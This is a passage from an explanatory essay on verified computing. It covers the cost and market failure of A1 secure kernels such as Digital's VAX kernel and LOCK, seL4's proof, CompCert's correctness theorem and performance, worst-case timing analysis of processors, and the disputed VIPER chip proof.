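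The developers kept their machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, off the company network, so nobody could plant a backdoor. On a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers used a single VAX 8800 running the kernel to edit, compile and write documents. Karger and colleagues considered its response times adequate. They were judging their own product, but they also relied on it to meet deadlines. Their experience shows that the kernel could handle a real workload, but it doesn't show how much slower the kernel was than ordinary VMS.

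Outside customers began full field tests in late 1989, and the team reported that the tests went very well. The team was also confident of an A1 rating, although it never completed the formal top-level specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines. Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

Steven Lipner, the manager responsible for Digital's security kernel, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling the product was better business than keeping an unprofitable one. The hardware the kernel ran on was near the end of its life, and it was slow and expensive next to newer VAX models. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers, and potential customers complained. Export rules for the highest security classes would have obstructed sales even to close NATO allies. Most importantly, Digital was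 about to offer a secure time-sharing system when customers were moving to single-user workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems but did not expect sales to repay the cost.

Honeywell's experience supports Lipner's view that there were too few buyers, although some of his colleagues disagreed. Its SCOMP system, the first to gain an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell moved SCOMP to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would add at most 5% to the market available to a B3 system. Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3.

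### What the LOCK records show

The cost of proof alone might explain why these systems failed if proof had made them far more expensive to build. The best evidence comes from LOCK, a secure system that Honeywell and its spin-off Secure Computing built for the National Security Agency. Government contract rules required both companies to record their hours by task. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) analyses the records for 1987 to 1992, when the project cost about $23 million.

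LOCK's software development took 211,391 hours. About 21% went to high-assurance work, mostly formal specifications and proofs, with a smaller part spent checking the encryption unit. This work added 26% to the hours spent on everything else. Formal assurance added 58% to the hours spent on the security-critical software alone. These figures leave out the official A1 evaluation, which Secure Computing, a young company, never completed because it could not risk the expense.

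Even with its security checks, LOCK ran a standard benchmark at about 97% of the speed of its hardware vendor's ordinary Unix, partly because a separate processor made the security decisions.

Smith also reports how the team discovered the flaws in LOCK's multi-level security, the part that keeps classifications apart.

| Activity | Share of security flaws found | Share of checking effort |
|---|---|---|
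| Writing system specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Writing formal design specifications | 25% | 27% |
| Matching specifications to code | 18% | 12% |
| Proofs | 25% | 8% |
| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

The three formal activities, from design specifications to proofs, found 68% of these flaws. This somewhat overstates their effectiveness, because LOCK's testing was limited. When the company later systematically tested access between security levels, it found many more flaws in the same mechanisms.

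The proofs also raised doubts. The LOCK team was not sure that its proof tool, Gypsy, was sound, and the machine proofs were too long to recheck by hand. The team had more success with proofs written for mathematicians to read. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted this kind of trouble. Gypsy had few users, which weakened the defence that a proof checker is tested by its many users.

The company then turned LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, which passes email between secret and unclassified networks. Over 90 days, developers, testers and the assurance team found about 205 flaws in it, only 24 of which concerned multi-level security. Most of the rest were ordinary faults that make a system crash or misbehave. Smith writes that LOCK had been too unreliable for serious use despite its proofs, and that the Guard reached customers around the world only after extensive testing.

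The Guard was meant to let approved messages move from secret to unclassified networks, but the proved policy forbade such transfers. Its mail software therefore bypassed the policy, and at first the proof did not show whether that software was safe. Later versions extended the specification to cover the software.

A 26% increase is substantial, but a buyer who badly needed security could have paid it. Delay did more damage. Smith recalls that by the time the original LOCK work ended in 1991, it was "a solution looking for a problem".

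### The market that government buying did not create

The 1972 panel had assumed that the government would pay for research, write specifications and order secure systems from contractors. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, an official at the Department of Defense, moved to a plan in which computer companies would build security into the products they sold to everyone and the government would grade the results. Lipner writes that officials called B1 "training wheels" and expected companies to begin at C2, quickly add the labels needed for B1, and then move up to the higher classes as demand grew.

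Government departments did not buy as the plan required. Their requests for bids often implied a requirement for strong security, but officials then waived or weakened it. Individual purchasing officers had good reason to do so, because development and evaluation took years. A highly rated system was therefore expensive and out of date when it arrived, and an ordinary one did more for less money. Each such decision reduced sales of secure systems, which raised their price and made the next officer more likely to choose an ordinary one.

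Companies also found it hard to predict what evaluators would require. IBM expected a C2 rating for one of its security products but got C1, because the product did not keep data from deleted files out of new ones. Evaluators began demanding design documents that the Orange Book did not require for the lower classes. One evaluator wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

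Sales to businesses did not make up for the missing government orders, because few businesses sort staff and documents into levels such as secret and top secret. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorized changes to their accounts than about stopping information from flowing to lower levels. Even military users found the rules awkward. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the late 1960s, gave every new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that users often created files they could not open again. Lipner cites a later Navy experiment with secure messaging, in which a system based on Bell and LaPadula's rules proved almost unusable.

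Meanwhile, personal computers gave the armed forces a cheaper way to keep secrets of different classifications apart. The armed forces built a separate network for each classification and carried disks between them when necessary. This was clumsy, but it let them use ordinary commercial software.

By 1990, Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems with a rating of B2 or higher. The government had by then lowered its aim to "C2 by '92", and a 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The policy worked, mainly because companies had their standard products evaluated at C2 and agencies had little else to buy. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, an account of a National Security Agency project, describes the government market as "far too small" to influence successful vendors.

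Proof was therefore only part of what buyers turned down. B2 and B3 systems, which did not need an A1 proof, also sold badly. Buyers were also rejecting the old hardware, missing features and a policy few of them wanted, all of which came with the proof. They could not easily judge how much extra security they would get for the money.

### seL4 and the proof of a smaller kernel

In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed the kind of code proof that the Orange Book had left for later. Their system, seL4, is a *microkernel*. It manages memory, allocates processor time, passes messages between programs and controls what each program may access. File systems, network software and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

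Programs on a microkernel have to exchange many messages, and critics had long expected this to make such systems slow. Heiser and Elphinstone (2016) recall arguments in the early 1990s that slow message passing might be inherent in the design, before Jochen Liedtke made it ten times faster. seL4 descends from Liedtke's L4 kernel. In the 2009 measurements, seL4's message passing was within about 10% of the speed of a hand-tuned commercial L4 kernel.

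The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The machine-checked proof had about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Roughly nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that others could reuse.

The team proved that the C code can do only what the specification allows, so the kernel never crashes, overruns a buffer or follows an invalid pointer. While working on the proof, they found 144 errors in the C code, after testing and other checks had found 16. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces its access rules and, if configured suitably, prevents information from leaking between programs. Another proof extended the result to the machine code for one type of processor, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

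The original proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, the assembly code and the handling of the processor's caches were correct. It covered only a single processor core and did not rule out leaks through timing, a kind of covert channel that had troubled designers in the 1970s. It also did not cover the programs that run on top of the kernel. A badly written driver may still fail, but it cannot take over a program that the kernel has isolated from it.

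seL4's users want this isolation. In the HACMS programme, Boeing put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and attackers given control of its camera software could not reach the flight controls. The Chinese carmaker NIO has since built seL4 into the operating system of its production cars. Desktop computers, phones and servers still run on large unverified kernels. OKL4, an unverified relative of seL4, went into more than a billion mobile devices.

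LOCK's formal assurance took 37,581 hours, or about 21 person-years, which was roughly as much effort as seL4's proof, but it hardly extended to the code itself. The seL4 team got further partly because it had better tools. It also had far less to prove, since LOCK's security-critical software ran to about 116,000 lines. And the seL4 team had designed its kernel with the proof in mind, whereas Digital and the LOCK team had struggled to keep specification and code consistent.

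The property proved for seL4 was also more widely useful. Bell and LaPadula's rules suited organizations that classify documents, but a carmaker and an air force can both use a kernel that isolates programs from one another. A manufacturer can keep its existing drivers and applications by running Linux in a virtual machine on seL4 and placing only its critical software outside Linux.

Funding mattered at least as much. Digital had to recover the VAX kernel's costs from sales of one product on one family of computers, and the kernel failed commercially. Public research money paid for most of seL4's proof, and seL4 has been free to use since 2014, so it never had to succeed commercially.

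## Does a verified compiler have to produce slower code?

The seL4 team removed the need to trust the compiler by extending the kernel's proof to the compiled machine code. Developers have to repeat this work for each program, whereas a proof of the compiler covers every program it translates.

A simple compiler translates each statement separately. The code it produces fetches the values from memory, does the calculation and stores the result back in memory, even if the next statement needs that result. An optimizing compiler looks for faster instructions with the same effect. It may keep a value in a *register*, one of the few storage places inside the processor, or move a calculation out of a loop that would otherwise repeat it.

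Such changes can alter what a program does. Suppose a routine returns early if b is zero and otherwise computes a / b. Division is slow, so an optimizer might start it before the test. On a PC processor, the program would then crash whenever b is zero instead of returning early.

The C language adds to the problem by leaving some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest integer. A compiler may assume that these never happen. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a case from Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code safely. Programmers introduced an undefined operation during a routine tidying of the source, and the compiler then removed a security check. The C standard allowed this, so the mistake was the programmers' and not a *miscompilation*, in which a compiler turns a correct program into a wrong one.

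### CompCert's passes

CompCert is a C compiler for critical software, and a machine-checked proof rules out miscompilation in most of the compiler. Xavier Leroy led the project at the French research institute Inria, which released the first public version in 2008. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) reports that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, a language and tool for writing and checking proofs. The compiler made up 14% of those lines and the correctness proof 76%.

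A program goes through eight intermediate languages on its way from C to assembly language, the readable form of machine code.

| Language | What the compiler has done by this stage |
|---|---|
| Clight | Fixed the order in which the parts of each expression run |
| C#minor | Spelled out conversions between types and simplified loops |
| Cminor | Decided which local variables must be in memory |
| CminorSel | Chosen operations that the target processor offers |
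| RTL | Turned each function into a graph of simple instructions, where most optimizations take place |
| LTL | Assigned variables to registers or memory |
| Linear | Flattened the graph into a list |
| Mach | Laid out each function's working memory |

According to the current manual, CompCert has 15 passes. Some translate from one language to the next, and others optimize within a language. Leroy describes the techniques as textbook material from the early 1990s, but he used an unusual number of languages to make the proof easier. Each pass changes little, so its proof is manageable, and if every pass preserves the program's behaviour, the whole chain does too.

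### What the theorem covers

A program's *behaviour*, in CompCert's theorem, is everything the outside world can observe: its inputs and outputs in order, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something undefined. Leroy writes S ⇓ B to mean that program S runs with behaviour B. If Comp is the compiler, S the source program and C the compiled code, the 2009 theorem is:

for all S, C and every B that does not go wrong, if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

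If the compiler accepts a program that never goes wrong, the compiled code behaves as the source prescribes. Anything an engineer has proved about the source's behaviour therefore holds for the compiled code too.

This version assumes that the source has only one possible behaviour, but some C programs have several. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes f() + g(), where f prints "f" and g prints "g". The C standard allows either order, so the program may print "fg" or "gf". The CompCert compiler calls g first and always produces "gf". The later theorem therefore requires only that the compiled code do one of the things the source allows.

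A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, as Leroy points out, so users still have to test whether CompCert accepts theirs. The theorem also does not protect a program that writes past the end of an array. The stray write may land in unused space or overwrite the function's return address. Running time and memory use do not count as behaviour, so the theorem would still hold if an optimization made a program ten times slower.

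### Proving one pass

Two programs that may run forever are hard to compare in full, so the CompCert team compares them step by step in a *simulation* proof. The team defines a relation between states of the original program and states of the transformed one, then proves that if two related states each take a step, the steps perform the same input or output and lead to related states.

Register allocation, the pass that assigns variables to registers, is a good example. A program can have any number of variables, but a processor has few registers, so variables have to share them.

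```
original            after allocation
a := x + 1          R2 := R1 + 1
b := a * x          R1 := R2 * R1
return b            return R1
```

Here x and b share register R1, and a uses R2. If x starts at 5, the original code sets a to 6 and b to 30. The transformed code puts 6 in R2 and then 30 in R1. Both versions return 30.

The relation that works requires only *live* variables, those whose present value a later instruction may read, to equal their registers. Requiring this of every variable would fail after the second line, when x is still 5 but R1 holds 30. That mismatch is harmless because nothing reads x again.

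Suppose this relation holds before an arithmetic instruction. The variables that the instruction reads are live, so their registers hold the same values and both versions compute the same result. The transformed version then writes the result to a register, which can break the relation only if another live variable was using that register. The proof therefore mainly requires the allocator to give different registers to variables whose values are needed at the same time. Similar arguments cover the other kinds of instruction, so the relation holds throughout the run, just as Hoare's equation held through every pass of his division loop.

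If an allocator broke the condition by putting a in R1 alongside x, the first line would overwrite the 5 with 6, and the program would return 36.

### Checking an untrusted optimizer

Finding a good allocation is hard because it should leave as few variables as possible in slow memory, but checking that an allocation is correct is easy. Leroy's team therefore left the search code unproved and proved the correctness of a small checker that confirms the condition above, along with two simpler ones. If the check fails, CompCert stops and reports an error.

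The same approach works for any pass. Suppose a checker, Validate(S, C), compares source program S with compiled code C, and someone has proved that C preserves the behaviour of S whenever the checker returns true. An unproved compiler that discards every result the checker rejects then gives the same guarantee as a proved compiler. A bug in the optimizer can produce slow code or make compilation fail, but it can't change what the program does. Runtime assurance also pairs an opaque component with an analyzable check, but here the check happens before the program runs.

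*Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor waits less. The checker runs the old and new versions of a block with symbols in place of numbers. If one version computes a × b before a − b and the other does the reverse, but both end with r2 = (a × b) + c and r3 = a − b, the checker accepts the change without any proof about how the scheduler chose the order.

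Checking also saves work for whoever writes the optimizations. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), AI coding agents took 8 to 20 times as long to build optimizations with a general proof as to build similar ones whose results a checker examines. But the checker has to run at every compilation.

### What the proof leaves out

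According to the manual, the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimizations. It leaves out the preprocessor, some simplifications of the C source, and the assembler and linker that produce the executable. It applies only when CompCert has compiled the whole program, so a program that uses a library compiled with GCC loses the formal guarantee.

The trusted base also includes Coq, the tools that turn the Coq code into a running compiler, and the formal definitions of C and assembly language. Leroy worried least about Coq and most about the definitions, because nobody can prove that they match the C standard or a real chip. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) adds that the way the compiler calls outside algorithms could introduce errors.

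Yang and colleagues showed how much these omissions matter by testing compilers on random C programs. They wrote a generator, Csmith, that avoids undefined operations so that each program has only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

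Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimization turned off. The totals are a poor way to rank compilers, because the researchers tested GCC and LLVM most heavily.

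Csmith found six bugs in CompCert that produced wrong code, all in the unproved part that prepares the C source. One made the test −1 <= (1 && x) evaluate to false when it should be true. Two further bugs came from the formal definition of a PowerPC instruction, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside it. CompCert generated an instruction with too large a number, and the assembler rejected it. In response to the first six bugs, Leroy extended the proof to cover more of the source preparation. Csmith then found no more wrong code in the development version in about six years of processor time.

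CompCert performs fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, so there were fewer places for Csmith to expose mistakes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because LLVM miscompiled programs even with its optimizer off. The bugs in CompCert were in unproved code and in a faulty specification, which is where one would expect them if the proof worked.

### How large is the performance gap?

GCC's optimization levels range from -O0, which is off, to -O3. According to the manual, CompCert's code runs at about 90% of the speed of code compiled by GCC 11 at -O1 on a 64-bit ARM Cortex-A72 processor. It generally runs twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code.

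The speed gap between CompCert's code and GCC's has changed little. In 2009 Leroy measured CompCert's code as 7% slower than that of GCC 4.0.1 at -O1 on a PowerPC 970, and 12% slower at -O2. Leroy and colleagues later compared it with GCC 4.1.2 on a Power7 and found it about 10% slower at -O1, 15% at -O2 and 20% at -O3. The project's developers made all these measurements, mostly on their own collections of small programs.

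Performance varies widely around the averages. David Monniaux, who presented the 2023 results of Bonneau and colleagues, compared their version of CompCert with GCC at -O2 on four processors. The slides do not specify the GCC version.

| Processor | Extra cycles on average | Best program | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A53 (ARM) | 10% | −23% | 87% |
| Rocket (RISC-V) | 29% | 0% | 184% |
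| Xeon (Intel) | 21% | −3% | 189% |
| KV3 (Kalray) | 8% | −13% | 88% |

Some programs ran faster when compiled with Chamois CompCert than with GCC, while one on the Xeon took almost three times as many cycles. Chamois CompCert has optimizations that official CompCert lacks. Two of these together reduced the number of cycles by 10% to 21% on average, so official CompCert would probably have done worse.

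The proof adds no instructions to the compiled program. CompCert's code is slower because the compiler lacks some optimizations, particularly for loops, and each new optimization needs a proof or a proved checker. For example, inlining, which replaces a call to a function with the function's body, took about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof, according to *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021).

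Monniaux and Six wanted CompCert to stop repeating calculations inside loops when the answer never changes. Proving this optimization correct directly would have required complicated reasoning about whole runs of a loop, so they split it into two steps that each have a simple proof. The compiler copies the first iteration of the loop in front of it, then removes any calculation whose result is already available. Compared with GCC at -O2, the improved CompCert's code took about the same time on one matrix benchmark, about 22% less on another, and about 38% more on a program that solves logic problems. A verified compiler can therefore match an ordinary one where someone has proved the necessary optimizations correct, but many optimizations still lack proofs.

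### Flight software and a nuclear plant

For some customers, CompCert is the faster choice because the alternative is a conventional compiler with optimization turned off. Aviation rules for the most critical software require developers to account for the machine code as well as the source, and optimization makes the two hard to match. Airbus generates most of its flight-control code from diagrams made of standard symbols, such as an adder or a filter. With optimization off, a conventional compiler turns each symbol into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. Engineers test each pattern once and then check that the program contains no others.

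This makes the code slow. Adding two numbers takes four instructions: two to load them, one to add them and one to store the sum. If the numbers are already in registers, an optimizing compiler emits only the addition instruction.

In *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*, Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues (2011) used a verified compiler to compile about 2,500 files from a realistic prototype for the MPC755 processor. They compared upper limits on how long the code could take to run with those for code from Airbus's usual compiler with optimization off. In flight control, these limits matter more than average times.

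| Compiler | Worst-case time | Code size |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | −12.0% | −25.7% |
| Usual compiler, optimized except for register allocation | −0.5% | +0.8% |
| Usual compiler, fully optimized | −18.4% | −38.2% |

The usual compiler still produced faster code when fully optimized, but Airbus had no practical way to approve that code because it had bought the compiler from another company and could not study its inner workings. The rules therefore excluded the faster, opaque option, which left the analyzable design with the performance advantage.

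A year later, in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues repeated the test with about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight-control program. The worst-case time fell by an average of 10.6% per task, and the code size by 13.8%. These gains may be smaller partly because the researchers made CompCert keep track of every symbol's inputs and outputs, so that engineers could still check symbols one by one. The slowest modules, which often wait for other hardware, improved by only 3.8%.

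MTU, a German engine maker, had a similar reason to switch. It builds diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants, and it had compiled the control software with optimization off. New bugs turned up in its old compiler from time to time, and MTU had to investigate each one and sometimes change its code. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that replacing that compiler reduced the worst-case processor load by about 28% and the memory needed for the stack, where functions keep their temporary data, by about 40%.

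To get approval for the new compiler, MTU divided the evidence into three parts. It tested the preprocessor with a suite of example programs, relied on the CompCert proof for the compilation, and used Valex to compare the final executable with the assembly code CompCert had generated. It also used an analyser, Astrée, to show that the source contained no undefined operations, since the proof would not otherwise apply. The C source needed only one change, although engineers also had to rewrite the interrupt-handling code in assembly language.

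The researchers included CompCert's developers and employees of AbsInt, the company that sells it. The large gains are still believable, because MTU compared an optimizing compiler with one whose optimizer was turned off. The gains would have been much smaller, or negative, against an ordinary compiler at -O2.

### Why GCC and LLVM kept the general market

Most software developers are free to turn on the optimizer, so CompCert would give them slower programs in return for protection against an uncommon kind of error. The CompCert manual calls miscompilation "an annoyance but not a major issue" for everyday software, because the source already contains far more bugs than the compiler adds. Ordinary testing runs the compiled program, so it can also catch the compiler's mistakes.

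Even people who care about proof may not accept the loss of speed. Monniaux and Six mention that someone adapted seL4 so that CompCert could compile it, but the resulting code was too slow. *Formal Performance and Compile Time Guarantees for Compiler Optimization Heuristics* (2026) observes that users also treat very slow code as a compiler bug, but verified compilers rarely guarantee anything except correctness.

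GCC and LLVM also became more reliable without proof. Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through successive versions. The rate of wrong-code errors fell from 0.2% in LLVM 1.9 to 0.0002% in LLVM 2.8, and from 0.04% in GCC 3.0 to 0.005% in GCC 4.5, though it rose in some versions in between. Part of the improvement came from fixing bugs that Csmith had found, so the figures may overstate the reliability of the later versions. They still support Hoare's explanation that severe tests and quick corrections make unproved software good enough for most users.

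The languages and processors a compiler supports matter as well, as does its price. CompCert compiles only C, while GCC and LLVM also compile C++ and other languages and support many more processors. GCC and LLVM are free for any use, but commercial use of CompCert requires a licence from AbsInt. A typical C program also contains some undefined operations, so CompCert's correctness theorem might not apply to it, even if its owner has paid for a licence.

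### CompCert in 2025 and 2026

CompCert is still under active development and is established in critical software. Version 3.16 came out in September 2025 and 3.17 in February 2026. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that the compiler had passed qualification, the formal approval of a development tool, for a new flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft. For the first time, developers of critical aviation software could count the use of a compiler as part of their evidence for certification. AbsInt did the work with guidance from Airbus, and the project called it "a huge effort". The qualification came 15 years after the first Airbus study.

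*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) reports that code generated for this safety system copies blocks of data very often. CompCert turned each copy into a built-in operation that its optimizations could not improve, and unproved code then expanded the operation into instructions. To improve speed, the researchers changed Chamois CompCert to handle these copies better.

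AI agents can now do some of the work of adding optimizations. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the proved core of CompCert 3.17 from Coq, now called Rocq, to Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active work to speed up the code that the compiler generates for PC processors. Compared with the original CompCert, the resulting compiler produced code that took 11.7% less time to run on 29 small tests and 6.9% less on ten inputs from a standard benchmark suite, and the correctness theorem still held. With the same amount of time on the Rocq version, the model achieved reductions of 2.3% and 2.2%. Each version had only one trial, so the difference between the two languages may be partly chance. The 11.7% improvement is about as large as the gap that CompCert's developers had measured between CompCert and GCC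 at -O1, though they used other processors and programs.

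## Why did processors become too complex to time exactly?

CompCert's proof covers what a program computes but not how long it takes. In a flight-control computer, a correct answer that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. The computer repeats the same tasks on a fixed cycle. If the cycle lasts 10 milliseconds and its three tasks never take more than 4, 3 and 2 milliseconds, they will always finish in time. Engineers therefore need an upper bound on each task's *worst-case execution time*, the longest it can take for any input and any starting state of the processor.

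Most companies estimated this time by running the task repeatedly and recording the longest run. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that this generally gives too low a figure, because testers can try only some of the inputs. Engineers who need a guaranteed upper limit therefore have to calculate it.

### Adding up the instructions

On simple 8-bit and 16-bit processors, each instruction takes a more or less fixed number of clock cycles, which the manual lists. The upper bound on the running time of two pieces of code that run one after the other is the sum of their bounds. Some programs never finish and so have no bound, but programmers of safety-critical systems avoid this by limiting how many times each loop can repeat.

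A task that checks 100 sensor readings might need 10 cycles to start, 10 to fetch and test each reading, and 12 more to correct a reading that is too high. If every reading needs correcting, the task takes 10 + 100 × (10 + 12) = 2,210 cycles. If the engineer knows that at most 20 readings can be too high, the longest possible time falls to 10 + 100 × 10 + 20 × 12 = 1,250 cycles. For large programs, analysis tools likewise multiply the longest time for each block of code by the number of times it runs, then search for the possible combination of counts that gives the largest total.

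### What a cache does to the bound

Processors sped up faster than memory did, so designers added a *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a task reads memory 1,000 times. Without a cache, each read takes 60 cycles, so the reads always take 60,000 cycles in total. With a cache, a read takes 1 cycle if the data is there (a hit) and 60 if it is not (a miss). If 950 reads are hits on a typical run, the reads take 950 + 50 × 60 = 3,950 cycles, about a fifteenth of the time.

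The bound improves much less. What the cache holds depends on what ran before, and an analysis tool may be able to prove hits for only 700 of the reads. It must then count the other 300 as misses, which gives a bound of 700 + 300 × 60 = 18,700 cycles. The bound equaled the typical time without the cache, but it is almost five times the typical time with the cache. An engineer who reserves 18,700 cycles for the task will usually leave nearly four fifths of them unused.

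Wilhelm and colleagues compared three published studies of how far calculated bounds exceeded the true figures.

| Year | Cost of a cache miss, in cycles | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 20–30% |
| 2002 | 25 | 15% |
| 2005 | 60–200 | 30–50% |

The tools improved greatly over those ten years, but the bounds did not get tighter, because each detail a tool could not determine added far more cycles to them than before.

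### When a faster step slows the program

Many fast processors also run instructions *out of order*. While one instruction waits for data, the processor runs later instructions that do not depend on it. This can produce a *timing anomaly*, in which a faster step makes the whole program take longer.

Suppose instruction A loads a value that B needs, and C computes a value that D needs. B and C share an arithmetic unit, which runs whichever is ready first. B occupies the unit for 4 cycles and C for 2, while D runs on a different unit for 5. C becomes ready at cycle 3.

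| | A hits the cache | A misses the cache |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes | 2 | 4 |
| B runs | 2 to 6 | 5 to 9 |
| C runs | 6 to 8 | 3 to 5 |
| D runs | 8 to 13 | 5 to 10 |
| All four finished | 13 | 10 |

The hit saves two cycles on A but lets B use the unit before C, which delays C and therefore D. The program finishes three cycles later than it would have after a miss.

Researchers observed another kind of anomaly on a real chip, the Motorola ColdFire 5307. This processor guesses which way a program will branch and fetches instructions in advance. A wrong guess loads useless instructions into the cache and pushes out useful ones. A cache miss can delay the fetching long enough to prevent this, making the run with the miss faster than the run without it.

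When a tool cannot tell whether a memory access on such a processor will hit or miss the cache, it has to follow both possibilities, because assuming a miss is not always safe. Each possibility may split again at the next uncertain step. Wilhelm and colleagues report that analysing a task could take a few minutes for a simple processor and about a day for complex software on a complex one. The results also depend on the tool's model of the processor being correct, and manufacturers rarely disclose enough for anyone to check it. Even so, aircraft and car makers used these tools routinely, and Airbus used the timing bounds they produce to evaluate the CompCert compiler.

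Processors with several *cores*, each running its own program, added another problem because the cores compete for memory. Suppose four cores take turns on one path to it. A read that takes 60 cycles alone may have to wait for three others and so take 240 cycles. The bound in the cache example then rises to 700 + 300 × 240 = 72,700 cycles, which is higher than the bound for one core with no cache.

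### VIPER

In the 1980s, engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, tried to build a processor simple enough to analyse, a 32-bit design called VIPER. One of them, Cullyer, explained in *Hardware integrity* that manufacturers documented commercial chips imprecisely and changed their internal design while the chips were on sale.

*The VIPER Microprocessor* (Kershaw, 1987) summarizes most of the requirements as "simplicity". VIPER had no floating-point arithmetic and no multiply or divide instructions. It needed fewer logic gates than the Z80, a popular 8-bit chip of the 1970s. It had no interrupts, the signals that let a device pause a running program, so programs had to check their devices at chosen points. The processor stopped if a signed addition overflowed, as one did in Bentley's binary search.

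Kershaw also wrote that formal techniques had shown that the design met its specification. A 1988 advertisement went further and promised "a proof that the chip conforms to it". NASA commissioned Computational Logic, a Texan company, to review the evidence. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found that the argument had gaps between the levels at which RSRE had described the chip.

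| Levels compared | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Instructions and the phases of carrying them out | Complete machine-checked proof |
| Instructions and the chip's main blocks | Unfinished machine-checked proof |
| Main blocks and logic gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns, which nobody had shown to cover every case |

Avra Cohn of Cambridge University spent six months on the complete proof, which took more than a million inference steps and exposed errors that an earlier hand proof had missed. However, the proof did not connect the instructions to the gates. The top-level specification also did not represent time, so even a proof that made this connection would not have shown how long a program takes.

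Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". Hunt had designed a rival verified processor, but this conflict of interest matters little because Cohn had given a similar warning. Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, conceded in a foreword to the review that the proof was incomplete but remained confident that the chip was correct.

The Ministry of Defence defended VIPER in Parliament, where a minister said that nobody had found an error in the design and that only "theoreticians" were debating whether it was proved (Hansard, 1991). *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) traced the controversy to a disagreement about what "proof" means. But a customer who read the advertisement could reasonably have expected an unbroken argument from specification to gates, and RSRE did not have one.

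The ministry had expected to use VIPER in critical equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988), but by May 1991 none of its safety-critical systems used the chip. Charter Technologies, which sold development tools for VIPER, sued the ministry over its claims. The company then went into liquidation (Hansard, *Charter Technologies liquidation*), and no court ruled on what "proof" meant.

The dispute probably hurt VIPER's sales, but the chip was also slow. RSRE's target was at least 500,000 operations a second, while Intel's 486, released in 1989, could run more than ten million. Intel's later arithmetic proofs did not slow its chips.

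### Precision-timed processors

In 2007 Stephen Edwards of Columbia University and Edward Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed *precision-timed* processors, which would let programmers control timing as exactly as results. They wanted to regain much of the speed that VIPER had given up, using methods that are easy to analyse.

One way to keep a processor's timing predictable is to have several independent programs take turns. If four programs start one instruction each in rotation, a program's previous instruction can be far enough along before its next one starts that the processor never has to guess which way a branch will go. Each program gets exactly a quarter of the cycles, whatever the others do. Instead of a cache, the processor has a small, fast memory that the software fills explicitly, so an engineer can tell from the program what the memory contains. Special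 instructions make a program wait until a stated time.

Researchers at Berkeley built working versions. The design suits a machine with many separate tasks, but a single program gets only its own share of the cycles, so it runs more slowly than on an ordinary processor. Programmers also have to manage the fast memory themselves or rely on a compiler.

Lee argued that the existing approach was also expensive. An aircraft maker that certifies its software on a particular chip may have to stockpile enough of those chips for decades of production, because a newer version could change the timing.

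Sales volume still favoured ordinary processors. A development cost of $100 million adds $1 to the price of each chip when the maker sells 100 million for phones or computers, and $10,000 when it sells 10,000 for aircraft. Most buyers of phones and computers want high average speed and have no use for a provable bound on execution time. Aircraft makers could therefore buy a faster, mass-market chip for far less than a specialised one and spend some of the savings on timing analysis. Wilhelm and colleagues predicted that developers would probably reject any proposal that gained predictability purely at the expense of performance.

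They also describe a compromise that resembles runtime assurance. A task runs on a fast processor and must reach a series of checkpoints on time. If it falls behind, the processor switches to a simple mode in which engineers can guarantee that the task will finish. But a chipmaker would still have to build the simple mode.

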